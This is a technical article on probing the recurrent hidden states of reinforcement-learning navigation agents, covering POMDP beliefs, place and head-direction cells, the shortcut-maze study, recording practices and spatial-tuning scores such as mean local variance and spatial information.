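# Probing the recurrent hidden states of reinforcement learning agents for spatial maps and landmark sensitivity

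## Navigation agents, hidden states and the idea of an internal map

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by reward. The agent receives observations from an environment and chooses actions, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In a navigation task, the environment is a room or maze, usually simulated, and the reward comes from reaching a goal. The agents discussed here are neural networks with a recurrent layer, whose activity at one time step feeds back into it at the next. The vector of numbers that the layer carries forward is called the hidden state, and it is the agent's memory within an episode (one attempt at the task).

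To learn how such an agent finds its way, researchers record its hidden state at every step and compare it with what was happening in the maze. They may find that a single component of the vector, called a unit, is active mainly in one corner, that the whole vector shifts when a landmark disappears, or that a separately trained model can recover the agent's coordinates from the vector. These measurements are called probes. Many of them come from research on rats, whose brains contain neurons that fire in one part of a box and hardly anywhere else. Researchers also took from that work the idea that a capable navigator has a map inside it.

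### Why the agent needs a memory

Two places in a maze can look the same, and what matters most may be out of the agent's view. The standard way to formalize this situation is as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The environment has a state $s_t$, such as the agent's position and heading and the layout of the walls. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which omits part of the state, and picks an action $a_t$, which changes the state and may bring a reward $r_t$.

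The current observation is then not enough to act well on. The full history of observations and actions is enough, but it grows with every step. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out the classical way around this. The belief $b$, a probability distribution over states given the history, keeps everything that matters for choosing actions, and it updates one step at a time. After action $a$ and new observation $o'$,

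$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

where $T$ is the probability that the action leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of getting that observation in $s'$. In a maze this amounts to shifting a guess about location by the step just taken, then marking down the places that don't fit the new view.

Computing the belief requires the rules of the environment, which a learning agent does not have. A recurrent layer has the same form with the rules left open:

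$$h_t = u_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input (the observation, sometimes with the previous action attached) and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights, and $h_t$ can come to hold whatever summary of the past helps the agent earn reward. The two usual designs are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both add gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much to overwrite. If a gate stays near "keep", the state can retain information about something the agent saw once for many steps.

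Nothing in this setup forces the hidden state to resemble the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether it comes to do so on small problems with known rules, where they could compute or approximate the true belief. One was the T-maze, where a sign at the start indicates which way to turn at the far end. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief, which is zero only when two variables are independent. It rose for the parts of the state that were relevant to the task and fell for the rest. Architectures that reached higher mutual information also earned more reward. This is good evidence that training on reward alone can lead the hidden state to encode what the task needs. It doesn't show how that information is encoded, because mutual information counts every kind of dependence, including kinds that a later layer could not easily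 use.

Those networks learned to estimate the return of each possible action. Many navigation agents instead have two outputs, an arrangement that goes by the name of actor-critic. The actor produces the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid o_t, h_t)$, a probability for each action. The critic produces the value, its estimate of the return still to come:

$$V(o_t, h_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid o_t, h_t\right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

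The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Agents perform much worse on harder tasks without memory. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in arenas of 96 by 96 cells, where the agent could see only a 9 by 11 window. When they replaced the 512-unit recurrent layer with a feedforward one, performance dropped sharply. This suggests that the hidden state contributed to performance, but the comparison doesn't show which of its contents the agent needed.

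### Place cells, head-direction cells, grid cells and Tolman's map

Three kinds of neuron supply most of the vocabulary, and Barry and Burgess (2014), in *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*, describe all of them.

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal's head is in one region of the environment, called the cell's place field. Different cells have different fields, so the set of cells firing at a given moment indicates where the animal is. In a different environment the fields rearrange, an effect called remapping.

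A head-direction cell fires when the animal's head points within a roughly 100-degree range around the cell's preferred direction, wherever the animal is. *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* credits the discovery to Ranck and a New York laboratory. The angle between two head-direction cells' preferred directions stays the same from one environment to the next.

A grid cell fires at many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Neighbouring grid cells have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, so one cell's pattern is a shifted copy of another's.

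Place cells often keep the same place fields when experimenters switch off the lights or remove some of the cues in a familiar room. A cell that keeps firing in the right spot in the dark cannot simply be responding to the view. Comparing a unit in an artificial agent to a place cell requires the same kind of evidence, and many units that look like place cells on a plot have never been tested this way.

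The idea of an internal map predates these recordings. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats form a "cognitive map", an internal layout of places that lets them work out routes they have never taken, rather than learning only chains of stimulus and response. His main demonstration used the Sunburst maze. Rats first learned a roundabout path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and offered a fan of new ones, and 19 of 53 rats (36%) chose the path leading almost straight to where the food had been. *From A to Z* recounts that, after the discovery of place cells, O'Keefe and Nadel proposed that the hippocampus contains such a map, which would make new shortcuts and detours possible.

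The Sunburst result has not held up well. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 13 published studies containing 47 experiments, including the original, and found shortcutting above chance in 17% of the experiments. Animals more often picked a path next to the one they had trained on, or showed no preference. In one study with human participants, the group that took the shortcut most often was no better than the others at pointing to the goal. Duvelle and Grieves add that the wider theory survives, since it also rests on other evidence, including neural recordings. Still, taking a shortcut is not enough to show that an animal or an artificial agent has an internal map.

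Artificial agents develop units that resemble spatial cells in the brain. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) reports units resembling place cells and head-direction cells in small networks trained to find a hidden platform. Agents with more direction-sensitive activity also took direct routes more often. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) reports units that develop localised place fields during learning.

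### The shortcut maze

Liu and Borisyuk followed their water-maze work with a shortcut task, described in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They took inspiration from a study comparing people from Padua, a city of winding streets, with people from Salt Lake City, which has a street grid and mountains on the horizon. The Paduans took shortcuts more often in a laboratory maze that offered both a familiar route and a shortcut.

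The simulated arena is a square of 300 by 300 units. A long wall separates a corridor, 50 units high, along the top edge, and the invisible goal is at the corridor's end, in the top right corner. The agent starts at a random spot below the corridor, facing a random direction. It can always reach the goal by a longer route through the corridor's permanent entrance. A pink stretch of wall around the middle of the corridor, the only coloured wall in an otherwise white maze, can block a shortcut. At the start of each episode, the simulation removes this wall with probability $p$, which opens the shortcut but also removes the maze's only landmark. Each agent trains with a single fixed $p$.

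No agent encounters a pink wall and an open shortcut in the same episode, so a unit that responds to the colour pink will look the same as one that responds to the shortcut being closed.

The agent observes the maze through 12 sight lines. Each returns the distance to the wall it hits and two numbers that encode the wall's colour, white or pink, which makes 36 numbers per time step. The agent can turn left or right by 0.2 radians, move forward 10 units, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; otherwise the episode ends without reward after 200 steps. The agent gets no reward for taking the shortcut itself. The shortcut helps only because reaching the goal after $n$ steps gives a return of $\gamma^{n-1}$, so fewer steps mean a larger return (and less risk of running out of time).

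Each layer of the network has 64 units. The recurrent layer is a GRU and is the last layer that the policy and value branches share, so past information can affect either output only through the GRU's 64 units. Training uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates the weights to favour actions that turned out better than the critic predicted, and limits the size of each update.

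At first the agents wander at random, and how soon one finds the goal depends partly on luck. Liu and Borisyuk therefore measure training time from the point when an agent's average episode length falls below 180 steps, and train for another 6 million steps. At 36 checkpoints they freeze a copy of the network and run it from the same 50 starting positions, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed.

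When the shortcut is closed, agents trained at every value of $p$ quickly reach the best possible performance. When it is open, agents trained at $p = 0.1$ use it in about 50% of episodes by the end of training, while those trained at $p = 0.3$ or more use it in nearly 100%. Agents trained at $p = 0.8$ reach about 90% after only 2 million steps. Agents therefore need only modest exposure to the open shortcut to learn to use it, and they use it at a far higher rate than they encountered it open.

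This differs from shortcutting in Tolman's sense because his rats had never seen the direct path before the test. Even the $p = 0.1$ agents met an open shortcut, with a reward beyond it, in about a tenth of their training episodes. An agent could score 100% with a rule not much richer than "go to the middle of the wall, and if there is no pink, go through". Some memory would help, since the agent may look away after checking, but it would not need a layout of the whole maze. The behaviour alone does not establish what the hidden state contains, which is a good reason to examine it directly.

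### Present, learned, used

Liu and Borisyuk describe representations as "correlations between the state of the environment and the activity" of the network. They then rephrase this: representations "act as an internal model of the world". The second statement is much stronger than the first. At least three separate claims are in play, where $x$ is some fact about the environment, such as position:

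- *Present.* The hidden state carries information about $x$, so that someone who has $h_t$ can predict $x$ better than someone who does not.
- *Learned.* Training put that information there. The same architecture with random weights, receiving the same observations, would carry less of it.
- *Used.* The information affects what the agent does. Changing the part of the hidden state that carries $x$, and nothing else, would change the agent's actions.

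A correlation, if it is not a fluke, establishes that the information is present. It doesn't establish that the information is learned or used.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that an internal state carries from information that is useful for the agent's goals, information in a usable format, and information that the system actually uses. In its example, the brain of a rat looking for food in a maze may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, in a form that a simple decoder can easily read, even if the texture makes no difference to where the rat goes. The paper also notes that a person's heart rate "represents" excitement in the most permissive sense of the word. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) is stricter. It argues that a representation should also play a part in what the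 brain does, and that only causal evidence can show whether it does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses whether an internal state needs the right history to be about something, or whether its role in the system is enough.

How much spatial information a probe finds depends on its decoder, and a linear decoder can miss much of it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)* applies map probes to a language-model agent in grid worlds. On 11 by 11 grids, a small nonlinear network identified the contents of cells with 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear decoder.

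A toy case shows how information can be present without being learned or used. Take a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal in cell 5. The agent starts in cell 0, and its one sensor reports the distance to the wall behind it, which equals its cell number $x_t$. Its hidden state is a single number, starting from zero:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t$$

Suppose the weights 0.5 and 0.1 were drawn at random and training never changes them. The policy has two actions, forward and back, and the weight from $h_t$ to each is zero. Training can change only a constant preference for going forward, and it makes that preference large.

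The trained agent walks straight to the goal every time. Its hidden state $h_t$ takes the values 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.43, 0.61 and 0.81 in the six cells along the way, so a decoder recovers the agent's position without error. But an untrained copy moved along the same cells produces the same values, and holding $h_t$ at zero throughout does not change the trained agent's path. The hidden state therefore contains a spatial code, but that code does not explain how the agent solves its task.

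If training in the toy example could also adjust the weights from $h_t$ to the actions, the agent could come to rely on a position signal that training never created. The information would then be used but not learned. Adding a second training objective could produce the reverse, a learned signal that the policy ignores.

Training a real agent usually adjusts all the weights together, but milder versions of the problem are still easy to find. In the shortcut maze, the input already contains 12 distances to walls, which carry a good deal of information about the agent's location. Almost any function of these distances, even a random one, will vary from place to place.

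In some experiments with foraging agents, Simmons-Edler and colleagues added a second training objective that trained the network to predict its own position. A linear decoder could then recover position from the hidden state, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Without the added objective, decoding fell to chance, so the task reward alone did not produce a position code that their decoder could find. Agents trained without the added objective did worse in large arenas and about as well in small ones. This suggests the position code helped over long distances, though the extra objective may also have changed other things in the network.

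Liu and Borisyuk propose ablation as future work for the shortcut maze. Disabling chosen units and watching whether the agent's route changes would directly test whether the agent uses those units to navigate.

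## Recording hidden states

Every probe starts from a recording, a table in which each row pairs the network's activity at one time step with the true state of the maze. Before any analysis, the researcher has to choose which layer to record, how much training the agent has had, and which paths it follows during recording, and each choice can change the result.

### Which layer

In the shortcut maze, Liu and Borisyuk analysed the GRU layer because it holds the agent's memory and feeds both the policy and the value, so it should contain information useful to both. For the water maze, they had instead analysed the first actor layer after the GRU, because the most striking maps appeared there. In that network, the sight lines feed straight into the GRU, and the actor and critic then each have two ordinary layers, with 16 units per layer.

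Lin and colleagues found much the same in a very different network, whose memory is a fixed module that passes each input along a chain of units. The units' information about location rose from layer to layer and peaked in the first layer after the memory.

The actor layer in the water maze receives only the GRU's output, so it cannot contain any information about position that the GRU lacks. It can only make that information easier to see in single-unit plots, so a clearer map in the actor layer does not show that the map forms downstream of the GRU. The actor layer is also one step closer to the action, so its units can appear tuned to position when they only drive actions. For example, if an agent always turns left in one corner, a unit that only promotes left turns will look tuned to that corner.

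The recurrent layer has the same problem when the policy reads it directly. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes a simulated drone that has to avoid other aircraft. Linear probes of the actor's LSTM recovered the drone's next action best, with a score of 0.91, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for its position and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest aircraft. This is expected because the policy picks the action from the LSTM's hidden state. A spatial map from such a layer needs checking against a map of the actions chosen in each place.

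Layers before the recurrent memory are a poor choice for recording. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained to find an object or a coordinate in simulated rooms. The researchers did not analyze the visual encoder, which processes each camera image, because it has no memory and because in some of their agents its weights stayed fixed during training.

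The recurrent layer is the sensible default for questions about memory. Picking a layer because its maps look best is risky, since with enough layers and units some maps will look good by chance. Recording every layer avoids this and takes little storage. One agent in the shortcut maze produces at most 36 × 100 × 200 = 720,000 time steps of evaluation data, and 64 numbers per step at four bytes each take up about 184 megabytes per layer.

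### The two vectors of an LSTM

A GRU carries one vector from step to step, so recording it captures the whole memory. An LSTM carries two, the cell state $c_t$ and the output $h_t$:

$$c_t = g^{f}_t \odot c_{t-1} + g^{i}_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = g^{o}_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ is component-wise multiplication, $\tilde{c}_t$ is the candidate cell state, and the three $g$ terms are the forget, input and output gates. Later layers receive only $h_t$.

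When an output gate is nearly shut, the cell state can hold information that barely affects $h_t$. For example, a component with $c_t = 2$ and an output gate of 0.01 has an output of about 0.01, which a probe could easily miss. If the cell keeps its value for fifty steps and the gate then opens to 0.9, the output jumps to 0.87. In a recording of $h_t$ alone, the information would seem to first appear when the gate opens.

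Recording both the hidden state $h_t$ and the cell state is worthwhile, as *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) did. Its agents navigate simulated copies of real houses without vision, knowing only their own movement and the goal's coordinates. The two vectors together contain 3,072 numbers. If the question is only what the policy can use at the current step, $h_t$ is the right vector. Cell state values can grow well beyond 1, while those of $h_t$ cannot, so it makes sense to rescale the components before giving both vectors to a decoder.

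Recorded states also need to be matched to the right time step. The blind agents have no collision sensor and can detect a collision only because the next observation shows less movement than expected. So when Wijmans and colleagues tested whether memory registers a collision caused by action $a_t$, they used the state at $t+1$. Papers also number their states differently. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) uses $h_{t+1}$ for the state that has just taken in the observation from step $t$, whereas Wijmans and colleagues call it $h_t$. In the shortcut maze, misaligning states and positions by one step while the agent moves forward shifts the recorded position by 10 units, the width of one cell in Liu and Borisyuk's 30 by 30 heatmap grid.

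### Whose trajectories

Researchers usually record hidden states while the agent follows its own policy. Liu and Borisyuk did this for most of their analyses. They make a good argument that, because training shapes the network's activity as part of that policy, the activity should be measured in situations the policy leads to. Place cells in animals also depend on the task.

The agent's movements then determine which places enter the data. Early in training, many water-maze agents circle the arena at a steady distance from the walls, and some of their heatmaps come out ring-shaped. The averaging formula in that study makes this worse. For each grid point, it adds up the unit's activity, weighted by how near the agent was, and divides by the total number of time steps. A unit with constant positive activity would therefore produce a map of where the agent had been. For the shortcut maze, Liu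 and Borisyuk divide by the summed weights instead, which removes this effect. But a location the agent never visited still gets a value, based on the nearest places it did visit.

Varying the starting points helps somewhat. Liu and Borisyuk used 100 random starts in the water maze and added 116 along the outer edge, all facing the centre. The added starts provide data from the edge and the first few steps inward, but after that the policy determines where the agent goes. In the shortcut maze, no episode starts inside the corridor, and a trained agent in the corridor is nearly always on its way to the goal. This makes it hard to separate tuning to place from tuning to heading.

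Agents often cover less of their environment as they improve. Lin and colleagues' agent at first moved throughout the maze, but eventually went to the bottom right corner from almost any start and continued to the goal from there. Paths from different starts overlapped less for a comparison agent with an LSTM and richer visual input, so maps from the two agents are based on different samples of the maze. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues spend most of an episode near a wall, so their recordings include little data from open floor.

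One number for coverage, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues include among their measures, is the entropy of the agent's position:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time steps spent in cell $i$. An agent that divides its time equally over all 900 cells of a 30 by 30 grid scores 9.8 bits. One that circles evenly through the 116 cells along the edge scores 6.9. It is worth reporting this next to any spatial score, together with a plot of the visits, since entropy doesn't show which cells are missing.

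Dwivedi and colleagues recorded the agents' hidden states along paths chosen by a person. Good agents follow much the same routes every time and seldom collide or revisit a place, so recordings of their own runs contain few of the events that a probe might look for. The person steering through the rooms was encouraged to explore everything, bump into things and revisit places. This produced 59 episodes for training the decoders and 42 for testing them, around 48,000 time steps in all. The researchers then forced eight networks, four trained and four with random weights in the recurrent layer, along the same paths.

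Human-steered data include plenty of collisions, but none caused by the agent's own choices. Dwivedi and colleagues could barely predict collisions from the hidden states of their object-finding agents. These agents may never register collisions, or may register them only when a move they chose fails. Human-steered data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Forcing several networks along one path is an instance of a more general method, the prescribed trajectory. The experimenter gives each network the current observation, lets it update its hidden state, ignores the action it picks and carries out the recorded one. Nothing in the shortcut maze is random after the start of an episode, so identical actions from an identical start give every agent the same 36 numbers at every step. Remaining differences in activity must come from the networks themselves. (In a world with moving predators,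 one would have to replay the observations instead.)

As a policy improves, the agent sees different things, which can be mistaken for a change in how the network encodes what it sees. To address this problem in their ordinary recordings, Liu and Borisyuk also recorded activity with behaviour fixed, using actions copied from an agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time. They wanted to know whether activity still separated the two routes. An expert's actions would have suited this test poorly, because an expert would hardly ever take the long route when the shortcut was open.

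Prescribing the agent's actions runs the network outside its own policy. After thirty imposed steps, its memory reflects a history it might never have produced, and if the hidden state had begun to encode a left turn, an imposed right turn contradicts it. Liu and Borisyuk noticed that controlled stimuli can weaken representations and might hide some entirely. A signal that survives on prescribed trajectories is therefore more convincing than one seen only in free behaviour, but a signal that disappears may still be real. Liu and Borisyuk recommend looking at both prescribed and free behaviour.

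Hidden states can also be recorded using animal paths. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) compares a long-trained agent with a model trained on the paths of mice, and reports similar spatial tuning in selected recurrent units of both. This suggests that the tuning does not depend on one particular set of paths. The comparison is less informative about forced replay, because the second model had already learned from mouse paths.

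Li and Liu went the opposite way from Dwivedi and colleagues and tried to remove mistakes from the data. Their agent sees only 3 by 3 cells of a 10 by 10 maze. Each time it reaches the goal, the simulator returns it to the start but leaves its hidden state alone, so its route through the same maze gets shorter over repeated runs. To capture the finished strategy, they look for a period $T$ after which position $q$ and hidden state $h$ almost repeat:

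$$\lVert (q_{t+T}, h_{t+T}) - (q_t, h_t) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

A loop that keeps meeting this condition may be a stable limit cycle, a closed path to which the agent and maze together return after a small disturbance. Li and Liu check this with the Lyapunov exponent, which is negative when disturbances shrink. For small ones it clusters around −0.004 in the trained network and +0.028 in a random one. The difference in sign counts for something, but a value so close to zero means that disturbances fade slowly. (They also give −0.1 to −0.4 as examples for mature cycles.)

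The researchers then disconnect the network from the maze and repeatedly feed it the observations from one good loop, starting from random hidden states. They keep only the runs in which the network's actions match the original ones. This gives clean data about a practised route but almost none about getting lost, hitting walls or working out a new maze, where memory probably matters most. Discarding every run with different actions also guarantees some correlation between the remaining hidden states and the route, so the selection itself produces part of the result.

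### Which stage of training

A single late checkpoint shows what an agent has learned, but tracking its development requires several. Dwivedi and colleagues used one checkpoint from just after 50 million steps, around where performance levelled off, although training continued to 300 million. Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints. The water-maze study used eight, four of them from the first 300,000 of 3 million steps.

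The 36 checkpoints in the shortcut maze are also concentrated early in training, because behaviour changes fastest then. Every checkpoint runs the same 100 test episodes, half with the shortcut open, so none has easier starting conditions than another.

Liu and Borisyuk count training time from $n_0$, the step at which an agent's mean episode length first falls below 180, so the aligned time after $n$ steps is $\tau = n - n_0$. Suppose one agent reaches $n_0$ after 0.3 million steps and another after 1.5 million. At $n = 1.6$ million, the first has been improving for 1.3 million steps and the second for 0.1 million, so an average over the two would describe neither agent. The delay also depends partly on $p$, because random wandering reaches the goal more easily when the shortcut is open, and agents trained at high $p$ therefore tend to start improving sooner. Without alignment, this earlier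 start could be mistaken for an effect of $p$ on the hidden state.

The threshold is easy to meet, though. A failed episode lasts 200 steps, so if successful ones take 50, a success rate of just over 13% brings the mean below 180. At $p = 0.8$, the agent could have used the open shortcut in all of those successes. At $p = 0.1$, the shortcut is open in only about a tenth of episodes, so the agent must have taken the long way in at least roughly a quarter of its successes. Two agents at $\tau = 0$ may therefore have learned different things. The series also begins at $\tau = 0$, so it doesn't include an untrained network, and anyone who wants that control has to record it separately.

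An agent's skill also affects how much data it produces. Over 100 episodes, an agent that always fails in the shortcut maze produces 20,000 time steps, while one that averages 40 steps per episode produces 4,000. Maps made from fewer steps are noisier. In the foraging task of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, agents early in training instead produce fewer steps, because they stay near their starting point and die sooner. The researchers therefore compared training stages using only time steps 1,000 to 6,000 in each arena. Drawing the same number of steps from each checkpoint deals with the noise, but not with differences in coverage.

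### What to log at every step

Simmons-Edler and colleagues log network activity, actions and environment variables at every step. They could not log the exact positions of all trees, rocks and lakes, however, and this limited what they could learn about landmarks. A workable minimum for a maze is:

- **Identity:** agent, random seed, training condition, checkpoint (raw and aligned), episode number and step number. Decoders later need the episode numbers for splitting the data.
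- **Input:** exactly what the network received, including the previous action if that is part of the input.
- **Activity:** the recurrent state before and after the update, with both vectors for an LSTM, and the output of every other layer.
- **Output:** the probability of each action, the value estimate, the action the policy picked and the action the simulator carried out. On a prescribed trajectory the last two often differ.
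- **True state:** position and heading before the action, any collision that followed, the reward, and any reset of the hidden state.
- **Surroundings:** walls, goal and landmarks, plus whether the shortcut is open and whether the pink wall is in view.

Dwivedi and colleagues tested for the distance to the target, the reachable points around the agent and whether it had visited a location before. These quantities don't need to be recorded during the run, because they can all be computed afterwards from position, heading and a floor plan.

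## Testing single units for spatial tuning

The simplest probe maps the activity of one unit at a time over the floor of the maze. Neuroscientists find place cells in much the same way, by marking where the animal was whenever the neuron fired. Drawing the resulting spatial heatmap involves several choices, and some of them can create a pattern on their own.

### Drawing a heatmap

For the shortcut maze, Liu and Borisyuk compute one value for the centre $g$ of each cell in their 30 by 30 grid. Every time step from the 100 evaluation episodes contributes, with a weight that shrinks with the distance $d$ between $g$ and the agent's position $x_t$:

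$$w_t(g) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x_t, g)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \bar h(g) = \frac{\sum_t w_t(g)\, h_t}{\sum_t w_t(g)}$$

Here $h_t$ is the unit's activity, and $\sigma$ sets how far the averaging reaches.

Suppose the agent moves along a straight line and the recording has only three time steps, at positions 10, 20 and 40, where the unit's activity is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. With $\sigma = 10$, the weights for the grid point at 20 are $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$, 1 and $e^{-2} = 0.14$, so

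$$\bar h(20) = \frac{0.61 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8 + 0.14 \times 0.5}{0.61 + 1 + 0.14} \approx 0.57$$

The visit at 20 counts most, but its neighbours pull the value well below 0.8.

At position 100, which the agent never visited, the formula gives 0.50, the activity at the nearest visit. The three weights add up to about 0.00000002, but the finished picture doesn't show this. Leaving a grid point blank when its summed weight is below some minimum solves the problem.

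Finally, Liu and Borisyuk standardise each map by subtracting the mean of its 900 values and dividing by their standard deviation, so every map has mean 0 and variance 1. This makes maps easy to compare but discards the size of the effect. A unit whose average activity varies between 0.500 and 0.501 gives as vivid a picture as one whose average varies between −1 and 1. Printing the original standard deviation beside each map would restore that information.

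The water-maze study instead used weights of $\exp(-d/\sigma)$ with $\sigma = 20$. These have a longer tail, so a visit 60 units away still counts 5% as much as a visit at the position itself. The study's maps also partly reflect where the agent went. With the three visits above, a unit whose activity is always 1 would get 0.66 at position 20 and 0.53 at position 40. Maps from the two studies therefore shouldn't be compared directly, even though they look alike.

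### Turning a map into a number

Thousands of maps are too many to judge by eye, so for the shortcut maze Liu and Borisyuk summarise each map by its *mean local variance*. They slide a 5 by 5 window over the heatmap, compute the standard deviation (not the variance, despite the name) of the 25 values at each of the 676 possible positions, and average the results. A low score means that neighbouring places have similar activity, which they interpret as strong coding of location.

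The score measures the smoothness of a unit's map, and some of that smoothness comes from the Gaussian averaging. In an agent that covers the floor evenly, a unit that is active at random, with no relation to place, would score close to 1 without smoothing, about 0.8 with $\sigma = 10$, and about 0.6 with $\sigma = 20$. Liu and Borisyuk do not state the $\sigma$ they used for the shortcut maze, so their scores are best read as comparisons within the study. Anyone using the measure elsewhere should compute it again after shifting the activity record in time relative to the positions, with the same smoothing.

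The usual score for real place cells is *spatial information*:

$$I = \sum_i p_i\, \frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda} \log_2 \frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time the animal spends in cell $i$ of the grid, $\lambda_i$ is the neuron's firing rate there, and $\bar\lambda$ is its average rate. The result is in bits per spike. A neuron that fires at the same rate everywhere scores 0.

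The two measures disagree sharply on some simple artificial maps. These values assume a 30 by 30 grid, even coverage, activity between 0 and 1, and no smoothing:

| Map | Mean local variance (lower means smoother) | Spatial information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Even ramp from one wall to the opposite wall | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| Active only in a 5 by 5 block near the centre | 0.29 | 5.17 |
| Active everywhere except in that block | 0.29 | 0.04 |
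| Stripes 5 cells wide, active and silent in turn | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The ramp gets the best smoothness score, although it gives the agent's position only roughly and along one axis. The map with one small field, which most resembles a place cell, scores worse. The striped map is perfectly reliable but scores no better than smoothed noise.

Spatial information has a different weakness. A unit that goes silent in one small block marks that block as precisely as one that is active only there, but its score is more than a hundred times lower. This makes some sense for neurons, which signal by firing. In a GRU, however, activity lies between −1 and 1, and a negative average makes the logarithm undefined. Adding a constant to remove the negative values doesn't help, because raising the activity of the single-field map by 1 everywhere cuts its score from 5.17 bits to about 0.01. For recurrent units,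 it is better to bin the activity and compute the mutual information between bin and location, which is the same for a map and its inverse. With limited data, this estimate is positive even for an untuned unit, so it also needs a shuffled baseline.

For the water maze, Liu and Borisyuk defined a score based on pairs of grid points. Let $\tilde a_i$ be the map's value at point $x_i$ after subtracting the mean. Then

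$$S_+ = \sum_{\tilde a_i > 0,\ \tilde a_j > 0} e^{-d(x_i, x_j)/50}\, \tilde a_i \tilde a_j, \qquad S = \frac{S_+ + S_-}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^2}$$

with $S_-$ defined in the same way for the negative values. Pairs of points with the same sign add more when they are close together and strongly active. For four points in a row, 50 units apart, the values +1, +1, −1, −1 give $S = 1.37$, and +1, −1, +1, −1 give 1.14. Maps with a few large regions therefore do well and finely patterned ones do badly, however consistent they are. A broad ramp beats a small place field on this measure too. A finer grid also raises $S$ for the same map, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of points.

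Tuning to heading needs a map over angles. The water-maze study divides the circle into 100 directions and averages activity around each. (It describes the formulas as identical to the spatial ones. With $\sigma = 20$ and angles in radians, however, no weight would fall below 0.85 and the map would be almost flat, so a replication should pick a width that suits angles.) The score is the *mean resultant length*. Each direction with above-average activity becomes an arrow pointing in direction $\theta_k$ with length $\tilde a_k$, and the score is the length of the average arrow:

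$$R_+ = \left| \frac{1}{n_+} \sum_{\tilde a_k > 0} \tilde a_k\, (\cos\theta_k, \sin\theta_k) \right|$$

The same calculation for below-average directions gives $R_-$, and the final score is the mean of the two.

If a unit responds equally to north and south, its arrows cancel and $R_+$ is zero. Liu and Borisyuk acknowledge this and show a unit that appears to respond periodically as the agent turns but has short arrows. Such tuning is quite likely in a square arena because many views nearly repeat every quarter turn. Doubling or quadrupling each angle before adding the arrows would detect two or four evenly spaced peaks by lining them up.

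There is also a difference of scale. $S$ stays the same if a unit's activity doubles, whereas the resultant length, as defined here, doubles with it. (The more common version divides by the total length of the arrows, which removes this effect.)

### How the scores change with training

In the shortcut maze, mean local variance drops sharply early in training and then levels off. The drop coincides with the agents becoming good at episodes in which the shortcut is closed, and local variance correlates with performance in these episodes across agents trained at every $p$. The agents' use of the open shortcut keeps improving long after the variance levels off. Liu and Borisyuk therefore suggest that spatially consistent activity is necessary for basic navigation but not enough for advanced strategies.

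The data support the second half of that statement, at least for the kind of consistency the score measures. The first half is more doubtful, because two curves can fall together without one depending on the other. The change in behaviour alone could also smooth the maps, since an agent that has stopped wandering arrives at each place from fewer directions and after more uniform histories. Redrawing the maps from prescribed trajectories would test this, but Liu and Borisyuk used such trajectories only to compare routes.

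Both water-maze scores also develop early and change little after about 1 million of the 3 million training steps. Some of these agents learned auxiliary prediction tasks alongside navigation. Among agents with category-prediction tasks, those that predicted which quadrant of the arena they were in reached the highest spatial scores. Tasks about heading, such as predicting which wall the agent faced, raised the direction scores most. These results are a useful check on the measures, since each score rises when training requires the information it is meant to detect.

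Agents with higher scores also swam straight to the platform more often, and the correlation was stronger for direction scores than for location scores. Liu and Borisyuk plausibly suggest that this is because the platform is always in the south-east corner, so an agent that knows which way is south-east hardly needs to know its own location. A task with a moving goal might favour location instead.

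They also warn that the difference may depend on how they defined the scores, which the scale effect makes plausible. A confident policy could have larger activity in the actor layer, where they recorded, and this would lengthen the direction arrows but leave $S$ unchanged. Standardising the direction maps before scoring them would show whether scale explains the difference.

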